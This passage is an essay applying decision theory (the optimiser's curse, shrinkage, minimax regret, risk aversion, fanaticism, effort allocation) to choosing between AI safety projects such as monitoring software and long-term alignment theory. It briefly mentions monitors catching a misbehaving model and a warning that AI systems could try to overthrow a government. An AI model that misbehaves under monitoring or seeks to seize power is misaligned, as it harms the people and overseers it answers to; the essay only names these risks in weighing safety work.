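The simplest example in Smith and Winkler's "The Optimizer's Curse" has three options that are all worth exactly zero, and each estimate has an independent, normally distributed error with a standard deviation of 1. The highest of the three estimates is 0.85 on average, so a person who chooses that option can expect to be disappointed by that much. With 30 such options, the average would be about 2.0.

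You can be disappointed even if you choose correctly. If the three true values are 1 apart, you will pick the best option 73% of the time, but the estimate for your pick will be 0.54 too high on average. If they are 3 apart, the figures are 98% and 0.07. The original paper reported 0.22 instead of 0.54 because of a simulation error, which Smith and Winkler's *Correction to: The Optimizer's Curse* (2007) fixed.

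The curse is worse when some estimates are noisier than others. In *The best cause will disappoint you*, the blogger titotal simulated a choice between 30 charities whose true effects varied with a standard deviation of 100 lives saved per million dollars. Half were "grounded" charities, whose estimates had an error of 50 lives. The other half were "speculative" charities, which were equally effective on average but whose estimates had an error of 200 lives.

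A speculative charity ranked first 93% of the time, and it was usually the wrong choice. Ignoring the speculative charities would have saved nearly twice as many lives. Because titotal made the two groups equally good, the result shows that noise alone can put the speculative group on top, not that speculative work is worse in general.

This problem especially affects bets on unfamiliar futures. Engineers can test monitoring software on today's models, but nobody can yet test a theory of alignment on AI that will be built 25 years from now. There are also many possible long shots, so the one that looks best stands out from many others whose estimates are just as noisy.

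One of titotal's readers argued that weak evidence might also be systematically too optimistic. Another reader had compared observational studies of development programmes with randomised trials, and found that the best observational method had an average bias of only −0.025 standard deviations, which was not statistically significant. That is somewhat reassuring for charities, but AI safety has no comparable trials to check its estimates against.

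### Shrinking the estimates

The usual correction is to move each estimate towards what you would have expected before making it, and to move noisy estimates further:

posterior mean = prior mean + [prior variance / (prior variance + error variance)] × (estimate − prior mean)

The *prior* is your view of similar projects before you look at this one in detail. Its mean is how good they are on average, and its variance (the square of the standard deviation) is how much they differ. The error variance is how far your estimate of this project tends to miss. The *posterior mean* is your revised estimate after combining the prior with that first estimate.

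Suppose that projects like A and C remove 6 basis points on average in the future that suits them best, with a standard deviation of 6. A's estimate of 10 has an error of only 3 because people can test monitoring software now, while C's estimate of 24 has an error of 9.

| | Estimate | Error | Weight on the estimate | Adjusted estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A in the early future | 10 | 3 | 36 / (36 + 9) = 0.80 | 9.2 |
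| C in the late future | 24 | 9 | 36 / (36 + 81) = 0.31 | 11.5 |

If the other entries stay the same, A now has an expected impact of about 4.8 basis points, B has 4.6 and C has about 3.3, so C falls from first place to last. C would have stayed ahead of A if the error in its estimate had been below about 4.5.

You can get a rough idea of your own error by repeating an estimate on different days. If you put C's effect in the late future at 15, then 24, then 33, your average is 24 and your standard deviation is 9. Contributors to Forethought's estimates of the stakes warned about this kind of variation in their own figures. The variation probably understates your error, because you may make the same mistaken assumption each time.

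Averaging independent estimates reduces the error. If four people each estimated C's effect with an error of 9, and their answers averaged 24, the error in the average would be 4.5. The adjusted figure would be 17.5, and C would move just ahead of A, by 4.83 to 4.81. If all four had read the same optimistic essay, their agreement would be much weaker evidence.

### When shrinking is a mistake

The correction can mislead as much as the original estimate if you choose the wrong prior. As titotal points out, the weight an estimate gets depends on how large your errors are relative to how much the projects really differ. Perhaps most theories of alignment achieve nothing and a few are extremely useful, so their true effects vary three times as much as those of ordinary safety projects. The prior standard deviation would then be 18, and C's estimate would get the same weight as A's and shrink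 only to 20.4. C would lead A by 5.6 to 4.8.

You can also count the same doubt twice. C's 24 basis points already include a 90% discount. If you based that discount on how often similar theories had succeeded, you have already used much of the information in the prior. The charity evaluator GiveWell multiplies its estimate for deworming by 0.13 because the evidence for higher incomes comes mostly from follow-ups to a single experiment. Titotal thinks adding a full correction for the optimiser's curse would be wrong, because GiveWell's adjustment already covers lucky trial results, one cause of the curse.

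Errors shared by all the options are less of a problem. If you have overestimated the total risk of takeover, your estimates for A and C may both be 30% too high, but their order will stay the same. A correction that assumes independent errors would then be too strong.

Some entries need no adjustment. C's effect in the early future is zero because nobody could finish the theory in two years, and there is no reason to raise that figure to match the average project. But a noisy low estimate should go up. If a hurried look suggested that an unfamiliar project would remove only 2 basis points, with an error of 9, the adjusted figure would be 4.8. The formula that lowers the estimates for promising long shots is therefore also a reason not to dismiss less promising projects too quickly.

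Relying on intuition doesn't avoid the curse, because gut feelings about projects also contain errors and you would still be picking the project that feels most promising.

### The argument over taking estimates literally

Karnofsky, who co-founded GiveWell, made a similar objection in GiveWell's *Why we can’t take expected value estimates literally (even when they’re unbiased)* (2011). He criticised people who multiply several rough guesses together, treat the result as the expected value, and ignore how reliable it is. He thought this approach would give them little reason to investigate surprising claims and would give charities an incentive to hide details that might lower the estimate.

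He compared a restaurant that has three reviews averaging 5 stars with one that has 200 averaging 4.75. Most people would trust the second rating more. The beer-rating site BeerAdvocate adjusted for small numbers of reviews by adding the equivalent of ten average reviews, at 3.66 stars, to each beer's score. By that formula, the first restaurant would get 3.97 stars and the second 4.70.

Karnofsky also argued that people who try to be cautious usually don't go far enough. Suppose your actions typically have a value of 0, with a standard deviation of 1. Someone claims that an action has a value of X, but the claim is so rough that its error is also X. The formula then gives

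X / (X² + 1)

which is just under 1/X when X is large, so a more extravagant claim is worth less. A person who instead assumes that the claim has a 99.99% chance of being worthless would still value it at X/10,000. If X is a million, that comes to 100, while the formula gives about a millionth. The result depends on assuming that the error grows in step with the claim, which is reasonable for a stranger making threats but not for every large estimate.

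Ord replied that he agreed with adjusting estimates towards a prior. For example, if someone scores 150 on an IQ test, you should expect a lower score on the next one. But he thought Karnofsky had mixed up two questions, whether to choose the option with the highest expected value and how to calculate that value. Karnofsky accepted the distinction and said he did aim to do the most expected good, but his complaint was about the calculations.

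Ord's second objection was that the bell-shaped distributions in Karnofsky's model don't suit every problem, which can make a large difference. Suppose 90% of theories like C would remove 4 basis points in the late future and 10% would remove 24. The mean and standard deviation are both 6, as before. If your estimate of 24 has an error of 9, Bayes' rule gives a 57% chance that C is one of the theories that would remove 24, and the adjusted estimate is 15.4 instead of 11.5. C is then still slightly worse than A. With an error of 7, the adjusted estimate would be 21.4 and C would be much better than A, whereas with a bell-shaped prior it would still be much worse.

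Jonah Sinick, another commenter, worried that intuition isn't sensitive enough to scale, so people need numbers to notice when the best projects are thousands of times better than typical ones. He thought calculation would be particularly useful for comparing ways to prevent global catastrophes.

Dario Amodei, who worked out the mathematics for Karnofsky's post and now runs Anthropic, disagreed. He accepted expected value as a goal but thought explicit calculations were often the wrong tool, much as you wouldn't explain the Second World War by simulating every particle on Earth. He warned that written numbers have a "dangerously seductive quality" because people forget the caveats. For poorly understood dangers, he thought the main question was whether anyone could do anything useful yet, and that you couldn't answer it with a detailed model.

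Sinick and Amodei were both partly right about choices like the one between A and C. Without the numbers, nobody would have noticed that C's lead depends on four percentage points of probability. But the adjusted figures depend on the choice of prior, and either project can come first under a reasonable prior.

Karnofsky later recommended "cluster thinking", in which you look at a decision from several perspectives and limit how much any uncertain one can affect the result. Part of his case was that successful forecasters combine several models. One of titotal's readers objected that this is evidence for averaging predictions, which doesn't limit extreme claims. If a project is a million times better than the rest according to one model, that model will dominate the average even with a 1% weight.

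### Choosing the smallest regret

If you don't trust your probabilities, you could use *minimax regret*, a rule that doesn't need them. For each future, you work out how much worse each option would be than the best one. You then choose the option whose largest shortfall, or regret, is smallest.

| | Regret if early | Regret if middle | Regret if late | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Project A | 0 | 4 | 23 | 23 |
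| Project B | 10 | 0 | 20 | 20 |
| Project C | 10 | 7 | 0 | 10 |

The rule favours C, just as expected impact did before the estimates shrank. But it would still favour C if the late future had only a 1% chance. C's expected impact would then be about 0.8 basis points and A's about 6.3, assuming the other two futures kept their relative probabilities. Being unsure whether a probability is 20% or 25% is a poor reason to use a rule that ignores the difference between 25% and 1%.

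Minimax regret also makes your choice depend on options you reject. Suppose someone proposes project E, which would remove 30 basis points if AI arrives early and none otherwise. C's largest regret rises to 30, E's is 24 and A's is still 23, so you should now choose A. The new proposal has changed your choice from C to A, although you don't choose the proposal itself. (E would also have the highest expected impact of the four, at 9 basis points.)

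The rule is also vulnerable to bad estimates. With the adjusted figures of 9.2 for A and 11.5 for C, the largest regret is 10.5 for A and 9.2 for both B and C.

In his interview with Wiblin, Ord lists minimising regret among 14 common mistakes in thinking about AI timelines. He means an emotion, the fear of feeling like a chump, which puts people off slow projects. The formal rule of minimising regret instead favours the slowest project here.

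Regret tends to be one-sided. It is easier to picture the researcher whose half-finished theory comes to nothing in 2028 than someone in 2050 who spent their career on a series of urgent projects and regrets that nobody developed the theory. Yet by the figures in the table, the second person has more to regret. Ord's criticism applies to both kinds of regret, since neither properly reflects how likely each future is.

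### Plans that work under many assumptions

Robert Lempert and colleagues at the RAND Corporation, a research institute, developed a more flexible approach called *robust decision making*. It is meant for problems such as long-term water planning, where experts can't agree on the probabilities. Analysts test a proposed plan under many assumptions, look for the conditions in which it fails, then improve it and test it again. They want a plan that works acceptably well in a wide range of cases, even if it isn't the best in any of them.

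A very small version of this would test the projects under three sets of credences. The table also includes two earlier options, the all-round project D and the policy of doing A first and then C if time remains.

| Early / middle / late | A | B | C | D | A, then C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% / 45% / 25% | 5.05 | 4.60 | 6.45 | 7.00 | 10.05 |
| 60% / 30% / 10% | 7.30 | 2.80 | 2.70 | 6.40 | 9.30 |
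| 10% / 40% / 50% | 3.10 | 5.20 | 12.40 | 8.00 | 13.10 |

D is the most robust single project. It removes at least 6 basis points in every future, so its expected impact is at least 6 basis points whatever the probabilities. C's expected impact, by contrast, is more than four times as large under the last set of credences as under the second.

Doing A and then C is better still, with the highest expected impact under all three sets of credences. It remains a good choice even if the estimate for C is so wrong that C turns out to be worthless, because you would still have done A. This is a better answer to the optimiser's curse than arguing about whether 24 should be 11.5 or 20.4, but it only works for someone who could do both projects.

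Sinick reached a similar conclusion in 2012. He thought the estimates for work on future technological dangers were so uncertain that it would be better to build a community of people interested in effective philanthropy, who could change direction as they learned more.

Robust decision making still requires someone to judge which credences are worth testing and what counts as acceptable. An option that passes many tests may have passed some of them because of errors in its favour, so the optimiser's curse remains. Analysts can also test only what they have put in the model. One of titotal's readers complained that analysts often lower a few numbers, call the result a pessimistic case, and conclude that a project is safe. They may never have considered that it could backfire. No set of credences in the table would reveal that C's theory might help a careless company build more powerful AI.

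### What would it be worth to know the date?

Instead of choosing a plan that can cope with uncertainty, you could try to reduce the uncertainty. If you knew when AI would arrive before you chose a project, you would choose A for the early future, B for the middle one and C for the late one. Before learning the date, you could expect to achieve:

0.30 × 10 + 0.45 × 8 + 0.25 × 24 = 12.6

If you don't know the date, your best option is C, with an expected value of 6.45 basis points. Knowing the date would raise that to 12.6, so the information is worth 6.15 basis points, almost as much as doing C. Decision analysts call this the *expected value of perfect information*, and no forecast of the date could be worth more to you.

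About half of that value comes from learning whether AI will arrive early. Someone who learned only that could choose A if it will and C if it won't, for an expected impact of 9.45. The other 3.15 basis points come from telling the middle future from the late one.

Real forecasts are worth much less than perfect information. Suppose a forecaster predicts whether AI will arrive early and is right 80% of the time, whether or not it does. If you follow the forecast, your expected impact is 7.97 basis points, so the forecast is worth 1.52 basis points, a quarter of the value of perfect information. If the forecaster is right less than about 59% of the time, the forecast is worth nothing, because C is the best choice whatever the forecaster predicts.

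You can use these figures to decide how much time to spend on forecasting. If your impact is proportional to the time you spend on your project, it would be worth giving up to 19% of that time to get the 80% forecast. You would need it before committing to a project, since a forecast that takes two years might arrive after the early future has happened.

The figure of 6.15 is probably too high because of another form of the optimiser's curse. In *The optimizer’s curse* (2026), the statistician Andrew Gelman considers decisions in which you first learn which situation you are in and then choose the option that looks best there. If you use the same estimates to make those choices and to value the whole plan, you will overestimate its value, because you have picked the highest estimate in every situation. With the adjusted figures for A and C, knowing the date would be worth 4.4 basis points.

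Learning in advance when AI will arrive is worth even less to someone who can change course. A person who does A and then C already achieves 10.05 on the original estimates, so knowing the date would add only 2.55. They will find out much of what a forecaster could tell them anyway, as they wait to see whether AI arrives.

You could also learn more about the projects. With the adjusted figures and a bell-shaped prior, learning C's exact effect in the late future would be worth only 0.07 basis points to someone choosing between A and C, because there is a 12% chance that the effect would be high enough to change the choice. But if theories are either mediocre or very good, as in the earlier example, learning which kind C is would be worth about 0.93 basis points. A researcher who thinks alignment theories are like that should look for quick ways to tell whether a theory is mediocre before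 spending ten years on it.

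## Is it reasonable to refuse a bet that will probably make no difference?

Someone who trusted every estimate might still turn down project C, the long theoretical bet, because it will probably achieve nothing. People often explain such a refusal as risk aversion, but that term covers three different attitudes.

You might be averse to bad outcomes, meaning that you care how the world turns out and prefer a sure result to a gamble with the same average. For example, you would rather save 10 lives for certain than have an even chance of saving 9 or 11. More exactly, you dislike any change that moves probability from the middle of the range of outcomes towards both ends without changing the average.

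You might instead be averse to having made no difference. Then you don't want to gamble with your contribution, which is how much better the world is than if you had done nothing.

Or you might dislike unknown probabilities, which economists call ambiguity aversion. Suppose one urn holds 50 red balls and 50 black ones, and another holds 100 red and black balls in unknown proportions. You win $100 if you draw a particular colour. Many people would rather draw from the urn with the known mix, whichever colour wins.

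### Fear of catastrophe

Expected utility theory ranks options by expected value, with each outcome's value given by a number called its utility. The philosopher Lara Buchak argues that a rational person may also give extra weight to the worse outcomes. Her rule, *risk-weighted expected utility*, ranks the outcomes from worst to best, with utilities u₁ to uₖ. In the form given in *Buchak on risk and rationality* (2014), it is

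REU = u₁ + Σ r(pⱼ) × (uⱼ − uⱼ₋₁)

The sum runs from j = 2 to k, and pⱼ is the probability of getting outcome j or something better. You start with the worst outcome, since you are sure to get at least that, and add each possible improvement, weighted by a function r of its probability. This risk function rises from r(0) = 0 to r(1) = 1. If r(p) = p, the rule is ordinary expected utility. A cautious person might have r(p) = p², so an 80% chance of something better counts as only 64%.

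Now suppose that only two outcomes matter, catastrophe with utility u₁ and no catastrophe with a higher utility u₂. Let q be the total probability of avoiding catastrophe. The two rules become

EU = u₁ + q × (u₂ − u₁)

REU = u₁ + r(q) × (u₂ − u₁)

The options differ only in q, the total probability of avoiding catastrophe. Since r always increases, a higher q means a higher score under either rule, so both rules rank the options the same way.

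The 25% chance of late arrival doesn't need to be counted separately, because q already includes it. If the risk of catastrophe is 20% when you do nothing, C raises q from 80% to 80.0645% and A raises it to 80.0505%. With r(p) = p², these probabilities get weights of 64.103% and 64.081%, so C still ranks above A. A more fearful person would have a more sharply curved r, but no such curve could rank A first. Beckstead and Thomas (2023), in *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values*, note that Buchak sometimes lets r be flat in places. A could then tie with C but not beat it.

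### More than two outcomes

The proof fails if some ways of avoiding catastrophe are better than others. Suppose avoiding it is worth 1 if AI arrives early or in the middle period but only 0.7 if it arrives late, and the takeover risks in the three futures are again 40%, 15% and 5%. Expected utility now favours A over C, by 4.98 to 4.65, but with the risk-averse weighting r(p) = p², C leads by 7.38 to 7.28. C prevents more catastrophes, while more of A's successes lead to the better kind of survival. A risk-averse person cares less about that extra quality, so risk aversion is a reason to accept the long shot in this case.

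Risk aversion can also count against a bet, especially one that makes good futures better. Suppose there is a 20% chance of catastrophe (worth 0), a 60% chance of a mediocre future (worth 1) and a 20% chance of an excellent one (worth 2). One project moves 10 basis points of probability from catastrophe to the mediocre future, and another moves 12 from the mediocre future to the excellent one. The second project has the higher expected utility, but under the risk-averse weighting r(p) = p², the first scores 16 and the second 4.8.

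Caution can also change how safety work compares with other good causes. Suppose a donor could either reduce the risk of catastrophe or feed people today, and the meals are worth the same whether or not a catastrophe follows. If r(p) = p² and q is humanity's chance of avoiding catastrophe, a small increase in q counts for 2q times its normal weight, while the meals keep their full value. Caution therefore multiplies the value of safety work by 1.6 if q is 80%, but by 0.6 if q is 30%. This gives a cautious pessimist some reason to choose the meals, but no reason to prefer A to C.

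### Wanting to have made a difference

Greaves, MacAskill and colleagues (2022) argue in *On the desire to make a difference* that people who refuse long shots are often averse to risk in how much difference they themselves make. They begin with a child drowning in a pond. Abdullah is better placed to rescue the child, but Jacinta jumps in first because she wants to be the rescuer. To set such cases aside, they measure the difference a person makes by comparing the outcome if the person acts with the outcome if the person does nothing. By that measure, Jacinta does more good by letting Abdullah jump.

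The wish to make a difference can still be strange. Jon hears of a landslide. If it is severe, he can save six people and 14 will die. If it is mild, he can save two and one will die. Jon hopes it is severe, because he would save more lives. Nobody would hope for an illness that takes 14 years off their life, rather than one year, because the treatment would restore more years. Jon's hope does no harm, though, since he can't choose how severe the landslide is.

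Uncertainty is what allows the wish to affect choices. In one of their main cases, a fair coin determines how good the world will be:

| | Heads | Tails |
|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 10 | 0 |
| Even option | 20 | 10 |
| Lopsided option | 10 | 20 + x |

The even option adds 10 however the coin lands. The lopsided option adds nothing on heads and 20 + x on tails. If x is small, someone who is risk-averse about their own contribution chooses the even option. But in terms of the world's total value, the even option gives equal chances of 10 and 20, while the lopsided option gives equal chances of 10 and slightly more than 20. The lopsided option stochastically dominates the even one, meaning that it is at least as likely to reach any given level of goodness and more likely to reach some, so anyone who cared only about how good the world is would choose it.

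The loss need not be small. If you value the square root of the difference you make, you will choose the even option for any x below 20. (Greaves and colleagues put the limit at 2.5, but equal scores require √(20 + x) = 2√10, so x = 20.)

Their other main case involves two people, Rio and Renzo. Each can choose a safe project that saves two lives but does some small harm x, or a risky one that saves either four lives or none. If both choose the risky project, exactly one will succeed. Each prefers the safe project because it guarantees that he saves someone. Together they save four lives and do 2x of harm, when the risky projects would have saved four lives without doing any harm.

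People who care only about the world can also get bad results together, for instance when two friends guess wrongly about where to meet for lunch. Greaves and colleagues reply, while admitting that the argument isn't watertight, that the friends go wrong because of false beliefs, whereas Rio and Renzo have no false beliefs and go wrong because of what they want. A reader commenting on an online *Summary* of related work by the philosopher Petra Kosonen wasn't convinced that such collective failures matter much, since nobody can choose the procedures everyone else follows. The coin case is harder to dismiss because it involves only one person.

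*Better difference-making views* proposes, among other repairs, measuring the difference without regard to which outcomes occur together. In the coin case, you would compare the worst result of acting with the worst result of doing nothing, and the best with the best. The even option adds 10 in both comparisons, while the lopsided one adds 10 and 10 + x, so the lopsided one wins. This avoids the bad choice but gives up much of the original wish, since you may now choose an option with a 50% chance of changing nothing.

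The most sympathetic defence is that people want their lives to mean something. A donor who pays for malaria nets can save children's lives, while one who pays to prevent extinction will probably achieve nothing. Greaves and colleagues think this explains the preference well, and they don't claim that every departure from benevolence is wrong. But they find it incoherent for someone who seeks meaning through benevolence to get it by choosing what is worse for the world. That objection applies to someone who says they are trying to do the most good, but much less to someone who openly keeps part of their time for work whose results they can see.

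### Is the safe project any safer?

Greaves told 80,000 Hours that people who want to be certain of making a difference shouldn't work on preventing extinction. One person's contribution is very unlikely to determine whether humanity goes extinct early.

This applies to A as much as to C. If the projects can avert a catastrophe but never cause one, A has about a 5 in 10,000 chance of averting it and C has about a 6 in 10,000 chance. So the chance of making no difference to whether catastrophe happens is about 99.95% for someone who chooses A and 99.94% for someone who chooses C.

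The earlier proof also works for this kind of difference, because again you either avert the catastrophe or you don't. For a cautious person with r(p) = p², C's lead over A grows from 28% to 63%. The payoff C needs to match a sure benefit grows much more, from about 1,550 times that benefit to 2.4 million times. So a strong enough wish to make a difference could be a reason to leave AI safety for a charity with near-certain results, but not to choose A over C.

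To favour A, you have to count something else as a difference. Rethink Priorities' *How can risk aversion affect your cause prioritization* asks whether work on existential risk is valuable only if it averts a catastrophe, or whether lowering the probability is enough. Suppose lowering the probability within a future counts, and a cautious person values the square root of each reduction in basis points:

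| | Chance of averting catastrophe | Chance of lowering the risk at all | Average square root |
|---|---|---|---|
| Project A | 0.0505% | 100% | 2.10 |
| Project B | 0.0460% | 70% | 1.77 |
| Project C | 0.0645% | 70% | 1.67 |

A now comes first and C last. But these scores depend on how finely you divide the futures. If you split C's 24 basis points in the late future back into a 10% chance of 240 and a 90% chance of nothing, its average square root drops from 1.67 to 0.84, although the project hasn't changed. If you keep dividing until catastrophe either definitely happens or definitely doesn't in each case, you are again ranking projects by their chance of averting it, and C comes first. There seems to be no good reason to stop dividing at the point that favours A.

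The remaining difference between A and C is mostly in the experience of doing the work. Someone working on A can see a company install the software and catch a misbehaving model with it, but someone working on C may go ten years without a comparable success. Visible progress helps people notice mistakes, find collaborators and keep going.

These effects belong in the estimate of what a person will achieve. C loses its lead if discouragement makes them more than 22% less effective on C than estimated, without a similar loss on A. Quitting could matter more. If C takes 15 years and a researcher has a 5% chance of quitting each year, they have only a 46% chance of finishing. If unfinished work is worthless, C's value falls from 6.45 basis points to about 3.0. With the same yearly chance of quitting, a two-year project's value would fall only from 5.05 to 4.6.

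That is a good reason for some people to choose A, provided the original estimates didn't already allow for quitting. But intermediate results or good colleagues might make a slow project bearable, and a funder who pays for C doesn't have to stay motivated for 15 years. Visible progress also isn't the same as averting a catastrophe, since even a perfectly installed monitoring system will usually be somewhere that was never going to cause one.

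### When the probabilities are unknown

The proof assumed a single probability for each future. Someone might instead think that several sets of credences are reasonable and have no way to choose between them. With the same takeover risks, the sets used earlier to test the projects also imply different risks of catastrophe:

| Early / middle / late | Risk of catastrophe if you do nothing | A (basis points) | C (basis points) |
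|---|---|---|---|
| 60% / 30% / 10% | 29% | 7.30 | 2.70 |
| 30% / 45% / 25% | 20% | 5.05 | 6.45 |
| 10% / 40% / 50% | 12.5% | 3.10 | 12.40 |

A common rule for such cases works out an option's expected utility under every set and then combines the lowest and highest:

value = α × lowest + (1 − α) × highest

A person with α above 0.5 is averse to unknown probabilities, and one with α = 1 looks only at the worst case. Unlike minimax regret, the rule uses probabilities, but several sets of them.

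The rule favors A over C only when α is above about 0.93 if you apply it to your own contribution, but above about 0.67 if you apply it to the chance that the world avoids catastrophe. Whichever project you choose, that chance is lowest under the early-heavy credences. A does far more good than C under those credences, so it works like insurance against the most alarming forecasts being right.

So a person who cares only about the world can have a reason to choose A. Greaves and colleagues describe a similar case, in which Catalina can build relationships with two political parties before an election whose odds are unclear. She will befriend both if she dislikes uncertainty about her own influence, but if she dislikes uncertainty about how the country will fare, she will tend to focus on the party whose victory would be worse for the country.

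They also show that ambiguity aversion about one's own contribution can lead to the kind of failure Rio and Renzo suffered. Bussaba and Rochana can each bet on an urn with a known mix of black and red balls or on one with an unknown mix. Bussaba wins if a black ball is drawn, and Rochana wins if a red one is. A winning bet saves 10 lives on the known urn and does slightly more good on the unknown one. If both bet on the unknown urn, exactly one of them will win, so the result is certain to be better than if both had bet on the known urn. But each may refuse because she doesn't know her own odds. If they were instead averse to ambiguity about the total good done, they wouldn't have this problem, because the total is certain once they both bet on the same urn.

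The case for A also has a weakness, because its rule considers only the two extreme sets of credences. The answer therefore depends heavily on which forecasts you accept as reasonable. As before, someone who can do A and then C doesn't have to choose.

### Tiny chances and enormous stakes

Philosophers have a separate debate about whether a tiny chance of something enormously valuable can be better than a sure good. Beckstead and Thomas imagine that you are dying and hold a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to swap it for a 99.9% chance of 10 years, then keeps offering trades that each multiply the years by ten and cut their probability by 0.1%. You accept 50,000 trades and die that night, because they left you with less than one chance in 10²¹ of an extremely long life.

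"A Paradox for Tiny Probabilities and Enormous Values" proves that every theory has to accept one of three unattractive conclusions. A *reckless* theory gives up any sure thing for a tiny chance of a large enough payoff. A *timid* theory sometimes refuses to accept a slightly lower probability of winning, however much larger the payoff becomes. The third kind of theory denies that if A is better than B, and B is better than C, then A must be better than C.

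Wilkinson, in *In defence of fanaticism*, accepts roughly what Beckstead and Thomas call recklessness, because he thinks avoiding it has worse consequences, such as making today's choices depend on what happened in ancient Egypt. Beckstead and Thomas explain how such dependence arises. If there is an upper limit to how much value the world can contain, great happiness in distant galaxies could leave almost no room for improvement here, so helping hundreds of millions of poor people would hardly matter.

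But recklessness also has serious problems. Beckstead and Thomas show that a reckless theory must prefer any chance of an infinite payoff, however small, to any finite good. It must also break one of two very plausible rules for comparing gambles. Barrett (2024), in *In Defence of Moderation*, considers fanaticism extremely counterintuitive and argues for a more moderate view.

None of this justifies rejecting a bet just because the future it needs has a 25% chance. By that rule, you would also have to reject any plan that needed two coins to land heads. The comparison between A and C doesn't depend on the stakes being enormous either, because the same stakes multiply both.

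One person's total effect is another matter, since it might be small enough to ignore. Kosonen (2022), in *Tiny Probabilities of Vast Value*, collects several thresholds below which people have proposed treating a probability as zero:

- 1 in 10,000, from the naturalist Buffon, because reasonable people ignore a 56-year-old man's chance of dying within a day
- 1 in 144,768, from the mathematician Condorcet, because the corresponding difference in daily risk between men aged 37 and 47 would keep nobody awake
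- about 1 in 2 quadrillion, from the philosopher Bradley Monton, who ignores the chance of a fair coin landing tails at least 50 times in a row

A and C are above all of these thresholds. If their estimated effects were ten times too high, both would fall below Buffon's threshold, and he would ignore them. A threshold between 5.05 and 6.45 in 10,000 would separate them, but it would discard A and keep C.

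Ignoring chances below a threshold also causes problems when many people do it. Kosonen imagines an asteroid that will almost certainly hit the Earth, and many defence systems that each have a tiny chance of stopping it. Suppose there are 10,000 systems, each with an independent 1 in 2,000 chance. If every operator launches, the chance of stopping the asteroid is over 99%. But if each operator ignores chances below 1 in 1,000 and launching has any downside, nobody launches.

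Kosonen says that people who discount small probabilities must consider the chance that everyone together will make a difference. The reader of the *Summary* saw no good reason for a utilitarian to do this, because a person can choose only their own action. That objection seems right, but it is mainly a problem for the threshold. An operator who multiplied a 1 in 2,000 chance by the value of saving the Earth would launch without needing to consider anyone else's chance of making a difference.

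A person who dislikes long shots can instead ignore the tails of the distribution, meaning the very best and very worst outcomes that are too unlikely to worry about. Kosonen thinks this is a more plausible form of discounting. If the risk of catastrophe is 20%, it is too likely to ignore in this way, so a small reduction in that risk would still count.

How much this matters for real work depends on the size of the effect. If takeover would kill everyone alive, A's 5 in 10,000 chance would save about 4 million lives on average, which is a strong case for the work even without counting future generations. A small donation is closer to the philosophers' examples. Kosonen uses deliberately conservative figures: a 0.1% risk of an AI catastrophe this century and a 1% relative reduction in that risk for each $1 billion spent. A $10,000 donation would then lower the risk by 1 in 10 billion. On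 average, that would save about 0.8 of a life among the 8 billion people alive today, while the same donation to malaria nets would save about 2.5.

On those figures, the donor has to count future people to prefer AI safety, though not unimaginably many. Kosonen calculates that 25 billion would be enough, which humanity would reach if it could expect to last another 265 years. In an expert survey she cites, the median estimate of the risk of an extremely bad outcome at any date was 5%. If the risk were 5%, the same donation would save about 40 people alive today.

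## How should a whole field divide its effort among futures?

A $10,000 donation hardly changes what the next $10,000 will achieve, so a small donor can reasonably spend all of it on one future. A whole field is too large to do the same. If everyone in AI safety worked on project C, the thousandth theorist would add far less than the first, and nobody would have built the monitoring software that a careless company might need next year.

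To find the best division, give each future a weight w. This is its probability times the leverage that effort would have there if every future had received the same amount of work. (Leverage already includes the stakes.) Let x be the share of the field's effort that a future gets, and let g(x) be the benefit from that much effort. The field wants the largest possible value of

Σ w(f) × g(x(f))

with shares that add up to 100%. If the last hour spent on the early future does more good than the last hour spent on the late one, the field gains by moving an hour from late to early. It should keep moving hours until the last one does equal good everywhere:

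w(f) × g′(x(f)) = the same value for every future that gets any effort

Here g′ is the slope of g. Suppose the three weights are 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2.

| Returns | Benefit g(x) | Value of the last unit | Best shares |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | x | w | 100% / 0% / 0% |
| Square-root | √x | w / (2√x) | 65.8% / 23.7% / 10.5% |
| Logarithmic | ln x | w / x | 50% / 30% / 20% |

With linear returns, the thousandth person achieves as much as the first, so everyone should work on the future with the highest weight. With logarithmic returns, the field should divide its effort in proportion to the weights, because the last unit of effort is then equally valuable in each future. Square-root returns, where doubling the benefit takes four times the effort, fall in between. The field should then divide its effort in proportion to the squares of the weights, which are 0.25, 0.09 and 0.04.

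It's hard to tell which curve fits AI safety, and the answer probably differs between kinds of work. But a rough division loses little. If returns follow the square root, a field that split its effort 50/30/20 would get 98.5% of the maximum benefit. It would get 94% with equal thirds and 81% if it put everything on the first future.

### What one person should make of the field's division

Suppose 1,000 people split 500/300/200 among three futures with probabilities 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and returns are logarithmic. One more person adds about 0.001 on any of the three, since 0.5/500, 0.3/300 and 0.2/200 are equal. If that person joins the first future, the next person to join it adds 0.5/501, which is only 0.2% less. Returns are therefore practically linear for one person, who gains nothing by splitting a working week three ways. The choice then depends on skills, so someone who would be 10%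 more effective on the late future should work only on that.

If the field has divided itself badly, a newcomer's best choice may be the future with the lowest weight. Suppose the 1,000 people are split 700/200/100. With logarithmic returns, one more person adds 0.7 thousandths on the first future, 1.5 on the second and 2.0 on the third. A newcomer would have to be 2.8 times as effective on the first future as on the third to make the first the better choice. With square-root returns, the second future comes narrowly ahead of the third, which weakens the case for going wherever the fewest people are.

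To reach the best division, 200 people would need to stop working on the first future. If 400 people read the same figures and all switched to the third, the split would become 300/200/500, and the third future would be the most overcrowded. People can avoid this by switching gradually, or by asking a few funders and employers what others are planning.

Large funders can't treat their own effect as negligible, so they have to divide their grants much as a whole field would. *AI safety funder bulletin*, a 2026 digest for people seeking grants, estimates that Coefficient Giving spent about $400 million on AI safety in 2025 and will spend about $1 billion in 2026. The 2026 figure is more than half of the roughly $1.8 billion that the digest expects from all the funders it lists, although some money may be counted twice.

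A small donor can sometimes pay for things that a large one can't. Astral Codex Ten's *Open Thread 451* points out that some partisan organisations, and especially political candidates, can't accept certain kinds of institutional money.

A person's skills can also suit them to work on a different future from the one they worry about most. Paul Christiano now warns that AI systems could try to overthrow a government as early as next year. Yet his main job is leading the Alignment Research Center, which is working on a theoretical backup in case today's alignment methods fail completely (Christiano and Wiblin, 2026, *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm*). That could be sensible even for someone who expects AI soon, if few others can do the theory.

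### When spreading out is a mistake

The case for spreading effort across futures assumes that the first few people working on each future achieve more than those who join later, but sometimes the first few achieve nothing. For example, an auditing body with three staff can't inspect anyone, and an inspection system that covers a tenth of the world's chips is easy to evade.

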